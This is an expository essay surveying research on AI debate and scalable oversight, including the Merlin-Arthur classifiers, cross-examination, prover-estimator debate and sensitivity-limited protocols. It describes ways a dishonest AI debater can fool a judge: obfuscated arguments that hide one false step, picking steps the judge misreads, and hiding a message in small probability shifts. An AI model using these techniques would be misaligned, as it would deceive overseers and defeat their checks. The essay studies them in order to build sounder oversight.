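A trained judge can give accurate answers for the wrong reasons. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with pictures of boats and islands. Sea and sky appear equally often in both kinds of picture, so neither is evidence for either class. But a helpful selector could show a patch of sea whenever the picture contains a boat and a patch of sky whenever it contains an island. A judge who learned this code would always be right, but anyone who took the patches as an explanation of the judge's decision would be misled.

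To prevent this, the design adds a hostile selector, Morgana. Arthur is the judge, Merlin shows him part of a picture to help him name the right class, and Morgana shows him part of a picture to make him name the wrong one. The names come from Arthurian legend, via the Merlin-Arthur protocol in complexity theory. Arthur sees one selection at a time, doesn't know who made it, and may answer "Don't know!"

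Morgana can exploit the code for boats and islands by showing Arthur the sky from a picture of a boat, which makes him answer "island". So Arthur learns to answer "Don't know!" to any patch of sea or sky. Merlin then has to show part of the boat or the island itself, which Morgana can't find in a picture of the other class.

Because Arthur can decline to name a class, Morgana gains nothing by leaving him unsure. She succeeds only if he names the wrong class. In the pure-critic game, by contrast, the opponent gains whenever it makes the judge less sure of the first debater's class, even if that class is right.

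Two measures, both of which can be calculated on a set of test pictures, describe how well Arthur does. Completeness is how often he names the right class from Merlin's selections. Soundness is how often he avoids naming a wrong class from Morgana's, whether by answering correctly or by declining. Neither is enough alone. For example, an Arthur who always declined would have perfect soundness and zero completeness.

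Wäldchen and colleagues use these measures to show how informative Merlin's selections are. They define the precision of a selection as the share of pictures containing it that belong to the same class as the picture it came from. A patch of sea has a precision of 50% if boats and islands are equally common, while that of a distinctive part of a boat might be close to 100%.

A high average precision also means that most selections have high precision. If the average is 99%, at least 90% of pictures must get a selection with a precision of 90% or more. When the two classes are equally common, an average precision of 90% guarantees that the selections carry an average of at least 0.53 bits of information about the class, out of a possible 1 bit.

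Their central theorem concerns the pictures on which Arthur fails, either because Merlin can't get the right answer from him or because Morgana gets the wrong one. If Merlin fails on 5% of pictures and the strongest possible Morgana succeeds on 3%, Arthur fails on at most 8%. The theorem then guarantees that within some set of at least 92% of the pictures, every selection Merlin makes has 100% precision.

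Suppose we leave out all the pictures on which Arthur fails, and Merlin selects a patch from a remaining picture of a boat. Arthur answers "boat" when he sees the patch. If a remaining picture of an island contained the same patch, Morgana could show it to Arthur and he would wrongly answer "boat". But then Arthur would fail on that picture, so we would already have left it out. Among the remaining pictures, the patch therefore appears only in pictures of boats.

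This argument requires Morgana to find any misleading patch that exists, but it doesn't require Merlin to play well. A weak Morgana would make Arthur look more reliable than he is. Wäldchen and colleagues prove another theorem that allows all three players to be imperfect. Its guarantee depends on how strong Morgana is compared with Merlin. They also use counterexamples to show that the debate game of Irving and colleagues doesn't straightforwardly provide a similar guarantee.

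The guarantee covers most of the pictures, but the few it leaves out can matter a great deal. Wäldchen and colleagues show this with a set of 14 pictures. In one class, six pictures each contain one fish, and a seventh contains six pieces of fruit. In the other class, six pictures each contain one of those pieces of fruit, and a seventh contains all six fish.

Merlin shows a fish for the first class and a piece of fruit for the second, whenever he can. Arthur is right about the 12 pictures that contain a single item and wrong about the two crowded ones, so he fails on only one picture in seven. But each fish and each piece of fruit appears once in each class, so every selection has a precision of 50% over the whole set, which is no better than guessing. Removing the two crowded pictures raises the precision of every selection to 100%.

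The problem arises because the fish are spread over many pictures in one class but concentrated in a single picture in the other. Morgana can use them to fool Arthur only in that one picture, so his failure rate stays low even though the fish are uninformative. Wäldchen and colleagues call this asymmetric feature correlation and measure it with a number, which is 6 in this example. A guarantee for the whole set has to account for this number. In earlier work on a similar game, Chang and colleagues avoided the difficulty by assuming that features occur independently, which is rarely true of real pictures or text.

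The number is hard to calculate for complex data, but Wäldchen and colleagues prove that it can't exceed the largest number of possible selections in any one picture. The limit is useful if Merlin has few options. If he could show any four of 36 cells, as the adviser in the 2026 experiment can, the limit would be 58,905. The true number might be far smaller, but a limit that high would not rule out uninformative selections.

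## Letting the opponent point to the error

The archive held either 60 good records and 40 bad ones or the reverse. When debaters could only show individual records, the judge did no better than guessing. Suppose they can also make written claims. Alice, who argues that most records are good, goes through the archive in order and, after each record, writes down how many good ones she has counted so far. Her list has 100 lines and ends at 60. Bob, who argues the opposite, may name one line. The judge reads that line, the line before it and the record Alice counted between them.

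If the archive holds 60 good records, every line is right and Bob gains nothing by naming one. If it holds only 40, Alice's count must rise on some line by more than the record justifies, and Bob names that line. The judge reaches the right verdict in both cases after reading a single record.

Letting the opponent point to the error is a simple case of cross-examination, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano brought into research on AI debate in 2020. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues work out how much reading this saves the judge.

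### Writing out every step

They treat a question as a string of n bits and its answer as the result of a calculation made of simple steps. Each step combines two values, both 0 or 1, by a fixed rule. An AND step, for example, gives 1 only if both values are 1. The values come from the question or from earlier steps. Everyone knows the list of steps, which theorists call a circuit, but the judge has no time to carry it out. Play runs as follows:

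1. Alice, who claims that the answer is 0, writes down the result of every step.
2. Bob, who claims that the answer is 1, accepts the calculation or names one step.
3. The judge reads the number of the step, the result Alice wrote for it and the two values it depends on.
4. Bob wins if the result doesn't follow from the two values. He also wins if he named the last step and Alice wrote 1 there, because that is the answer he is arguing for. Otherwise Alice wins.

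Suppose the question is whether the bits 1, 0, 1, 1 contain an odd number of 1s. We can answer this with three XOR steps, each of which gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. The first step combines the first two bits and gives 1, the second combines the last two and gives 0, and the third combines these results and gives 1, which means the number of 1s is odd.

Alice has to end at 0. If she writes 1, 0, 0, her last result is wrong, because 1 and 0 differ. She can fix it by writing 1, 1, 0, but then the second result is wrong, because the last two bits of the question are both 1. Alice can move the error to an earlier step, but she can't remove it, because she can't change the question.

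The same reasoning works for a calculation of any length. If Alice's final result is wrong, Bob can go through her steps in order and stop at the first wrong one. That step's inputs are right, so its wrong result can't follow from them, and the judge will see the mismatch. If Alice has done the calculation correctly, Bob has no mismatch to name.

The three values alone are almost no evidence about the answer, since a false calculation may contain thousands of correct steps. A correct step counts in Alice's favour only because Bob would have named a faulty one if he could. Milgrom's sceptical buyer draws a similar conclusion from what a salesman leaves out, but here the inference is built into the rule, so the judge only has to compare three values.

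### Counting the bits

Debate query complexity is the number of bits the judge must read to be sure of the right verdict. The judge may choose each bit based on what it has already read.

In cross-examination, Bob needs log₂ m bits to name one of m steps, and the judge then reads three more. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore prove that the judge never needs more than

log₂(number of steps) + 3

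bits. For a million steps, Bob's message takes 20 bits, so the judge reads 23. Doubling the length of the calculation adds one bit.

Another procedure lets the debaters argue without writing out the calculation. It suits circuits built from alternating layers of AND and OR steps. Suppose Alice claims that the last step, an AND, gives 0. At least one of its inputs must then be 0, so she points to one she says is 0. If that input comes from an OR step, both of the OR's inputs must be 0 for her to be right, so Bob points to one he says is 1. They take turns until they reach a bit of the question, which the judge reads.

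The judge reads one bit per layer to follow the path, and then one bit of the question. If ten layers connect 1,024 question bits to the answer, the judge reads 11 bits. But for a circuit with a thousand layers and a million steps, the judge would need to read 1,001 bits, compared with 23 under cross-examination.

No procedure can use far fewer readings than this. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge must be able to reach any of them. The judge's first reading is always in the same place, the second can be in either of two places, the third in any of four, and so on. Ten readings can therefore reach only 1,023 places, so a question of 1,024 bits needs at least 11. In general, the minimum for a question of n bits is slightly more than log₂ n.

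The parity problem shows how much the debaters' claims contribute. Suppose the judge must decide whether 1,024 bits contain an odd number of 1s, and each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A judge who reads 1,023 of the bits directly still has a 50% chance of being wrong, as in the XOR problem on which feature debate failed.

With cross-examination, Alice writes down after each new bit whether the total so far is odd or even, which takes 1,023 XOR steps. Bob uses 10 bits to name a step he says is wrong, and the judge reads three more bits to check it, so 13 bits settle the question. If the rules allow only AND and OR steps, with values reversed where needed, each XOR takes three steps. The calculation then has 3,069 steps, and the judge reads 15 bits.

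At most one or two of these bits come from the question itself. The rest are Bob's pointer and Alice's claims about subtotals. If Alice gets a subtotal wrong, one reading can expose the error, whereas revealing a bit commits her to nothing about the other bits.

It would be hard to prove that any particular problem needs many more readings than the minimum. If someone showed that a problem in NP (the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check) needs log₂ n + 6 bits, then the calculation would have to take at least 8n steps. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the best lower bound anyone has proved for an explicit problem of this kind is about 5n.

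### Calculations too long to write down

Some calculations are too long for Alice to write out in full. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) describes a method for these, based on an old idea in complexity theory. Suppose a calculation takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps but uses only 1,000 bits of memory. Alice states what the memory contains halfway through, and Bob says which half contains the error. Alice then states what the memory contains in the middle of that half, and Bob chooses again. After 100 rounds, only one step is left in dispute.

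The judge now has about 100 memory states to check, or 100,000 bits. But this checking is itself a calculation, so Alice can write out every step of it and Bob can point to one he says is wrong. If the checking takes a million steps, the judge reads 23 bits.

In the 2026 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this device for their main theorem, which concerns a class of problems called PSPACE/poly. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. A typical example is working out who wins certain two-player games with perfect play. The suffix "/poly" means that the computer may also receive advice, whose length is limited in the same way. This advice can depend on the question's length but not on its content.

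By the theorem, PSPACE/poly contains exactly the problems that a debate can settle while the judge reads at most a fixed multiple of log n bits. The device just described proves one half, since Irving and colleagues had already shown in 2018 that debates with a polynomial-time judge can decide everything in PSPACE. For the other half, the debaters can leave out any part of a debate that the judge would never read. A judge who reads so few bits can reach only a modest number of places in the debate, so the debate becomes short and the judge's behaviour fits in a table that the computer can receive as its advice.

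Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a question a million bits long, and say that around 20 readings are enough, however complex the problem. The bound in their theorem is slightly weaker, because the multiple of log n depends on the problem. For a million bits, the bound is still very small, at 43 readings if the calculation has n² steps and 63 if it has n³.

### Reading at random

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that letting the judge choose places at random and make occasional mistakes barely reduces how much the judge must read. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, a judge who may be wrong up to a third of the time must still read at least log₂ n − 3 bits. For the parity of 1,024 bits, the minimum falls from 11 bits to 7.

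The proof uses pairs of questions that differ in a single bit and have opposite answers. For each pair, one set of messages fits both questions. Alice writes what an honest debater would write about the question whose answer is 0, and Bob does the same for the question whose answer is 1. The judge can then tell the questions apart only by reading the bit that differs. With fewer than log₂ n − 3 readings, the judge can reach less than an eighth of the bits. In at least seven-eighths of the pairs, it therefore can't tell the questions apart and gets one of the two wrong. Its error rate is at least 7/16, or about 44%.

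An older theorem may seem to contradict this. In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) proved that, with the right debate format, a judge who reads only a few randomly chosen bits of a debate can still tell almost certainly who won. Such a judge can decide any problem in PSPACE by reading a fixed number of bits, however long the question is, and tossing a number of coins proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question.

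The two results count different things. The 1995 theorem counts only the bits the judge reads from the debate, although the judge also reads the whole question. The debaters must also write their arguments in a code that spreads every statement over many positions, so a false statement affects a large share of them and a judge who reads positions at random is likely to find a problem. In *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, Drucker later found a way to make such debates much shorter.

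This approach suits problems with an exact mathematical definition. The 1995 construction depends on the PCP theorem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that this theorem is false for calculations that consult a "black box", such as a human rater whose answers follow no known formula. Cross-examination still works in that case, because the judge can ask the rater the disputed question.

### Debaters with limited time

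The 2026 theorems assume debaters with unlimited computing power, so an honest Bob might be able to win only through a search that no real system could carry out. The 2024 protocols avoid this. They are called "doubly-efficient" because both the honest debater and the judge have little work to do.

If a calculation takes T steps, an honest debater needs time proportional to T log T, which is little more than it takes to do the calculation once. Alice does the calculation and writes down the results, and Bob repeats it and looks for differences. Whichever of them is honest wins this way, even if the other has unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues thus prove that, for calculations of this kind, lying is harder than refuting a lie.

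Some steps in their model are human judgements. If an AI system drafts a long contract, one step might be a lawyer's judgement of whether clause 12 is ambiguous. The debaters predict these judgements, and real people judge only the step that Bob disputes, so a longer contract does not require more human judgements per debate.

However, the method requires that the argument consist of steps that people could check from beginning to end if they had enough time, and that Bob be able to redo them. If Alice instead invents a long argument of her own, Bob may be sure that it is wrong without being able to say where. These theorems do not cover such obfuscated arguments.

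Each step must also make sense on its own. A judge can check a step in a circuit from two values, but to tell whether clause 12 of a contract is sound, the judge may have to read definitions scattered over 80 pages. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes experiments from 2020 by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their opinions on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

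### When people disagree about a step

Reasonable people will disagree about some steps, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also designed a protocol in which each judgement has a probability. In their example, a researcher wants to find out whether caffeine helps college students learn by combining existing studies, leaving out any with clear flaws in their methods. Alice might report that 75% of people would say a certain study has such a flaw. If Bob disputes this, human raters examine the study. Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 75%, and otherwise Bob wins.

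If Bob doesn't object, a random draw decides whether the study counts as flawed, with a 75% chance that it does. Each debater picks a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. The study counts as flawed if the result is at most 0.75. Because each debater picks without knowing the other's number, the draw is fair if at least one of them is honest.

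The protocol requires the final result to be stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this stability with a number K. If the probabilities of the individual judgements change by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer changes by less than K times that amount. An average is very stable, with K close to 1, but parity is not. If each of 1,024 judgements has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, the average moves by at most 0.1 percentage points, but the parity comes out wrong about 44% of the time. The 13-bit debate about parity works because the judge can read each of the 1,024 bits exactly.

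An honest debater wins at least 60% of the time under this protocol. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict raises accuracy to about 98% with 101 independent debates.

The number of ratings needed for a disputed step doesn't depend on the length of the calculation, but it is very large. The protocol as written requires 192 × d² × log 100 ratings, where d is 150K. For K = 1, this comes to about 20 million. A tighter proof could lower the number, but the judge has to notice a discrepancy of 1/600, and an ordinary opinion survey would need roughly 350,000 answers to estimate a share that precisely. The number of ratings also grows with K², so a calculation with K = 10 needs 100 times as many. The theorem shows that cross-examination can work despite noise, but it doesn't give a practical method.

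A debater can also exploit the protocol's tolerance for small errors. Holland and colleagues show that, when K = 1, Alice can shift every probability she reports by a little under 1/2,400 with almost no effect on who wins. She can hide a message in the direction of the shift, and the message becomes easier to read with more rounds. In their example, a debater correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe while hinting that poor maintenance is to blame, which was not part of the question.

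One proposal is to let Bob challenge Alice's average error over many recent rounds, as well as a single report. A window of 256 rounds is enough to catch a constant shift of 1/2,400, and a debater who shifts that much then wins at most one debate in 150. The drawback is that the judge has to examine every round in the window.

### A judge who gets the disputed step wrong

Suppose a judge misreads the disputed step 10% of the time, at random. The verdict is then wrong 10% of the time, whether the calculation has a hundred steps or a million, because the judge checks only one step. If the same judge worked through a million steps alone, it would make about 100,000 mistakes.

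Repeating the check helps. If three judges examine the step independently and the majority decides, the verdict is wrong only if at least two of them are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The error falls from 10% to 2.8%, and with five judges it falls to about 0.9%.

These figures assume that judges err independently. Suppose half of the 10% comes from steps that every judge misreads in the same way. Three judges then lower the error only to about 5.8%, and no number of judges can bring it below 5%. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* therefore treats noise and systematic error separately. A procedure can overcome noise by taking enough samples, but it must also withstand errors that are the same every time. Biases can produce such errors, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias*.

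Even 5.8% is too optimistic, because it assumes that the disputed step is a typical one. In cross-examination, the debaters choose which step the judge reads. Suppose a calculation has a million steps and the judge always misreads ten of them, so that its error rate on a random step is one in 100,000. A dishonest Bob who knows the ten can still win every debate against a truthful Alice by naming one of them. A dishonest Alice can put her false result at one of the ten, and if that is her only error, Bob cannot point to any step that the judge will recognise as wrong.

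The frozen judge in the image experiments had the same weakness, since a strong adviser could search for the few views that fooled it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises the related concern that when AI systems carry out safety research, optimisation pressure concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. A judge's average error rate on ordinary steps is therefore a poor guide to how the judge will do in a debate. A more useful test would let a capable debater search for steps that the judge misreads. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when human judgement is wrong on some set of questions.

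### Doing without an honest opponent

Cross-examination also fails if Bob sees an error and keeps quiet. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally able models, one of them truthful, and that this may not be realistic. They study what a judge can learn from a single model.

No efficient method of this kind exists for calculations in general, but Chen and colleagues show that one exists for robust calculations, whose results stay the same when a small fraction of the judgements they rely on are wrong. Suppose the result can change only if more than 5% of the judgements are wrong. A model that defends a false result must then misreport more than 5% of them, and 59 random checks have a more than 95% chance of finding at least one misreport. The judge must also make the model commit to all its answers before revealing which ones will be checked.

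Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, do this by restoring the model to a saved state before each question, so that it can't adapt its answer to earlier questions. This works only if the model has nowhere else to store what it has learned. They tested the method on calculations that consult a classifier like the judge in the 2018 experiment. The largest consulted it 67 million times. The judge needed only about 76 consultations in a typical run and had less than a one in a trillion chance of accepting a false result. But checking saved time only for calculations with more than about seven million consultations.

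*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* models a person who reviews a single AI system's claim and rejects it as soon as one check fails. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass, but when the person can make mistakes, it also makes a true claim more likely to be rejected. If the person wrongly fails a correct item 10% of the time, a true claim passes 59 checks only 0.2% of the time. With an honest opponent, it needs to pass only one check, which it does 90% of the time. A rule that tolerates some failures would reject fewer true claims, but it would need many more checks to tell them from false ones.

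Random checks don't work for parity, because one false entry among 1,024 reverses the result. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, offer a different way to handle such calculations. Whoever supplies a judgement signs it cryptographically, so the model can't misreport it later. The judge then doesn't need an honest opponent or a robust calculation, but it has to trust the signers.

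## Ruling out claims that hang on a single item

Cross-examination can fail against obfuscated arguments because the honest opponent has no error to point to. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in *Debate update* in 2020.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics problems about icebergs, trains and balls on strings. They chose judges who passed a short test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so the problems would be hard for them. The debaters listed claims supporting their answers, and each round moved on to one disputed claim. Changes to the rules dealt with several tricks, such as evasive answers and vague statements that a debater could later reinterpret.

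A dishonest debater still had one tactic that worked. They could build a long argument out of plausible steps, with a fatal error that the honest debater couldn't locate. Barnes and Christiano thought this was possible for every physics question they had studied.

They give a recipe in formal logic. Suppose a debater has to defend a false answer F. The debater picks some statement S that seems about 50% likely to be true, and makes two claims:

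1. S is true.
2. If S is true, then F is true.

Because F is false, exactly one of these claims is false. If S is true, the false one is claim 2, and otherwise it is claim 1. Neither debater knows which. The dishonest debater then defends each claim the same way, using a new uncertain statement each time, which produces four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims and still only one is false. The honest debater knows that a false claim exists but has a 1 in 1,024 chance of picking it.

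A similar problem arises with RSA-2048, a number 617 digits long. Quick tests prove that it isn't prime, but nobody has found its prime factors. A dishonest debater can pick a number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. An opponent who could always tell which half of the claim was false could find a factor by repeatedly halving the range. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to cause trouble in practice, because the dishonest argument looks so different from the honest proof that a judge could learn to distrust it.

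The physics arguments were harder to tell apart, because the honest ones were long too. Two honest arguments already contained about 30 claims each when the debaters had worked them out less than halfway. The debaters' probabilities for the smallest claims differed by at most 4 percentage points, and a judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. In both kinds of argument, one side says the steps are sound and the other says there must be an error somewhere. Any step the judge checks will be correct if the argument is honest, and almost certainly correct even if it is dishonest.

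Barnes and Christiano give examples but no failure rate, and they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. So we don't know how often a dishonest debater would succeed this way.

They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if checking random steps would probably expose an error. Short arguments meet this condition, and so do long ones whose conclusion can be false only if many of the steps are false. Later protocols try to make debaters use the second kind of argument.

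### An opponent who estimates instead of pointing

In the game that Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed, the opponent doesn't have to locate the error. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator:

1. Alice answers the question and splits her claim into sub-claims.
2. Bob estimates how likely each sub-claim is to be true.
3. Alice picks a sub-claim to pursue and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right.
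4. Alice splits that sub-claim, and the game continues until a claim is simple enough for a person to judge.

In each round, Alice gains if Bob's new estimates disagree with his earlier one in the direction she predicted, and loses if they disagree in the other direction. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's new estimates. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes rise each round, so Bob can't gain by lying early and telling the truth later.

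Suppose Alice makes ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% probability of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob's estimate will be off by only 0.1. If she again hides a false one among ten claims in the next round, his estimate will be off by at most 0.01. Alice's reward depends on the size of Bob's error, so she earns very little from a flaw that she can't locate either.

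This can also defeat an honest Alice. Suppose her claim is true but would be false if any of its 100 sub-claims were false. Bob says that exactly one of them is false and that it is equally likely to be any of them. This gives her claim a probability of zero, but his estimate for each sub-claim is 99%, only one point from the truth, so Alice has no large error to point to.

The protocol therefore needs a stable argument. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if the verdict on the main claim has at most a probability ρε of being wrong when the answer to each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. For the claim that needs all 100 sub-claims, ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each can make the verdict certain to be wrong. For a claim about what most of a large number of studies show, ρ is 4 if two-thirds of them support it.

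The original version instead defined stability using the probability of each sub-claim given the ones before it, which caused an error in the main theorem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) corrected the error. The difference between the definitions matters for Bob's trick with the 100 sub-claims, because his overall estimate for the last sub-claim is 99%, but his story implies that it must be false if the first 99 are all true.

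If an honest Alice has a stable argument and knows the answer to every sub-claim in it, she can now secure a minimum reward whatever Bob does. If Alice often gives false answers, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward below that minimum. This average is over all training questions, so Alice may still do well with a false answer to a particular question. When the conditions hold for nearly all questions and training reaches equilibrium, she answers nearly all of them correctly.

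The second half of this guarantee is hard to use in practice. Bob's strategy has to suit the particular Alice he faces, and the bound on the computation he needs contains the factor 2³ʳ, where r is the number of sub-claims per round. This factor is 32,768 for five sub-claims and about a billion for ten. The proof constructs his strategy with a procedure that needs the true answers, so it shows that a good strategy exists but not that training will find it. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's proposal, Irving added that Bob must know what Alice knows, because a much stronger Alice could find errors in his estimates that he couldn't avoid.

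### Measuring how easily a claim tips

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives Bob a simpler task. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which of them are true. Bob can then win by showing that the main claim is too sensitive to errors in the sub-claims, or he can pick one sub-claim at random to pursue. When the debate reaches a claim that a person can judge, Alice wins if her answer matches the person's.

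Both sides agree beforehand on a rule for deriving the answer to the main claim from the answers to the sub-claims. A set of sub-claims is a sensitive block if reversing all of Alice's answers to them would reverse the answer to the main claim. Suppose Alice says that three sub-claims are all true. If all three must be true for the main claim to be true, each one is a sensitive block by itself. If only a majority must be true, any two form a sensitive block, but one alone does not.

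Fractional block sensitivity measures how many of these blocks can fit side by side. Give every sensitive block B a weight w(B) of zero or more, and solve this problem:

maximise the sum of all w(B), where for each sub-claim the weights of the blocks containing it add up to at most 1

The sensitivity is the largest possible total weight. When all three sub-claims must be true, each block can have a weight of 1, so the sensitivity is 3. Under majority rule, each sub-claim belongs to two of the three pairs, so each pair can have a weight of ½ and the sensitivity is 1.5. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a true argument's sensitivity is the smallest ρ for which the argument is stable.

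This is a linear program, meaning that it maximises a weighted sum under limits that are also weighted sums. Every linear program has a dual, a second problem with the same optimal value. The dual here gives a weight t(i) of zero or more to each sub-claim i:

minimise the sum of all t(i), where the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1

Bob picks each sub-claim with a probability equal to its weight in the solution divided by the total weight. If Alice's main answer is false, the sub-claims she answered wrongly must form a sensitive block, because correcting them all would correct the main answer. The weights in that block add up to at least 1, so Bob picks one of these sub-claims with a probability of at least 1 divided by the sensitivity.

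The weights can be unequal. Suppose a claim is true if a document is genuine and at least two of three witnesses are reliable, and Alice says that the document is genuine and all three witnesses are reliable. The document is a sensitive block, and so is any pair of witnesses. The dual gives the document a weight of 1 and each witness ½, for a total of 2.5. Bob therefore checks the document 40% of the time and each witness 20% of the time. If the document is forged, or if two witnesses are unreliable, he has a 40% chance of finding a problem. If he chose evenly among the four, he would expose a forged document only 25% of the time.

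### Ninety-nine papers

Li and colleagues illustrate the rule with an AI system that writes a social science paper. The paper relies on a statistical assumption, which the judge will accept if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. If there are 99 published papers, Alice needs at least 50 that meet both conditions.

Alice says that 66 papers support her. If her main claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is lying about at least 17. Bob then has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about 26%, of finding a lie by checking one of the 66 at random. Eleven independent checks raise his chance above 95%. In the dual, each of the 66 papers has weight 1/17, which gives a sensitivity of 66/17, or about 3.9.

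Now suppose Alice says that only 50 papers support her. A single lie may be enough to make her main claim false, and a random check finds it only 2% of the time. The number of checks grows quickly as her claimed majority shrinks:

| Papers Alice says support her | Fewest lies if the main claim is false | Sensitivity | Chance that one check finds a lie | Independent checks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
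| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% | 5 |
| 80 | 31 | 2.6 | 39% | 7 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% | 11 |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 | 18% | 15 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 11% | 26 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% | 149 |

If Bob picks each paper independently, he can pick the same one twice. Even if he avoids repeats, he has to read 48 of the 50 papers to reach 95%.

A limit on sensitivity is fixed before the debate, and Alice loses at once if she exceeds it. With a limit of 4, she has to claim at least 66 papers. The robust calculations that Chen and colleagues studied would meet a looser limit, since tolerating 5% wrong judgements means a sensitivity of at most 20.

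### Following one branch among billions

A person may not be able to judge whether a whole paper is correct, so Alice may have to split that sub-claim too. If she splits each claim into 99 sub-claims in each of five rounds, the full argument ends in 99⁵ claims, about 9.5 billion, but one debate follows a single path and ends with one human judgement.

Suppose the sensitivity is at most 4 in every round and Alice's first answer is false. Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a false sub-claim in the first round and, each time he picks one, at least the same chance in the next. After five rounds, the debate therefore ends at a false claim with probability at least (1/4)⁵, or 1 in 1,024. Catching Alice takes on the order of 1,024 debates, and 3,067 are enough for a 95% chance of catching her. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgement, but the debaters would have to work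 through all 9.5 billion branches.

A single debate is weak evidence of who is right, since a lying Alice may win 1,023 times out of 1,024. The judge has to repeat the debate and reject her answer if she loses even once. This works because an honest Alice never loses, provided the judge never makes a mistake.

Li and colleagues assume such a judge. If the judge instead wrongly rejected one true final claim in 1,000, at random, an honest Alice would lose at least one of 3,067 debates about 95% of the time. The judge could allow her a few losses, but it would then take roughly 16,000 debates to distinguish her loss rate of about 0.1% from the most successful liar's rate of about 0.2%, with a 5% risk of error either way. The method greatly reduces the number of judgements, but the remaining ones must be very accurate.

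### What each side can guarantee

Alice wins every debate, whatever Bob does, if she can find an argument of low enough sensitivity and answer all its sub-claims correctly. If her answer is false, Bob's way of picking sub-claims gives him at least the calculated chance of catching her, however she plays. These guarantees hold for each question separately, whereas prover-estimator debate keeps Alice honest only on average. Alice can often choose among several arguments that pass the test. Holland and colleagues point out that a correct verdict doesn't determine what else her choice of true statements conveys.

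Li and colleagues call honesty a dominant strategy for both debaters, and they expect this to make training more stable than in prover-estimator debate, where Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's. The usual definition is stricter, and requires a dominant strategy to do at least as well as every alternative. Bob's random picks guarantee a minimum chance of success, but he would do better by picking the false sub-claim directly if he knew which one it was.

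Bob needs only Alice's answers and the agreed rule to make these picks. He needs no knowledge of the subject, so the judge's own computer could do the same work. This removes the need for two equally able debaters, but the guarantee also makes no use of anything an opponent might know.

Li and colleagues also prove that no other method can do much better if human judgement is a black box. This means that the only way to find out how a person would judge a claim is to ask. They treat Bob and the judge as one checker who can see Alice's whole argument and choose each question in light of the earlier answers. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the argument has d levels, a checker who asks m questions can do little to tell a true argument from the most deceptive false one. Its chance of accepting the argument differs between the two cases by at most

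m / ρᵈ

With a sensitivity of 4 and five levels, a checker with an error rate of at most 5% in both cases must ask at least 922 questions. The final claims must all be different, since otherwise one answer could settle many of them.

The example of the 99 papers shows why. Suppose the 66 papers that Alice cites support her. An adversary could pick 17 of them at random and replace them with papers that contain a hidden flaw. The main claim would then be false, but nothing would look different until the checker read one of the 17. A checker that reads m papers has at most an m × 17/66 chance of reading a flawed one, however it chooses them.

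Because this limit applies to each argument separately, Li and colleagues call their protocol instance-optimal. A less sensitive argument for the same conclusion would still take less work to check.

Better methods exist when the judgements follow a known formula, because the checker can then use the formula as well as individual answers. Li and colleagues doubt that this would work for people, since using such a formula would be like reading the code behind human judgement. They leave open whether a weaker assumption would help, or whether a protocol could use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

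In a reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes suggested one way such knowledge might help. Debaters who understand the mathematics of prime numbers can quickly tell whether a step in the proof of a primality test is right, but they have no similar shortcut for finding the false half of the argument about RSA-2048. If a protocol could detect when debaters could find an error, the judge could trust some long arguments even though a single false step would invalidate them.

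### True claims that the rule shuts out

With a sensitivity limit of 4, Alice can't honestly defend a true majority of 50 to 65 papers out of 99. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this kind of loss in prover-estimator debate because their protocol can't distinguish true arguments from false ones when both are unstable. But if Alice loses because her claim is too sensitive, she may still be right, so her loss is not evidence for the opposite answer.

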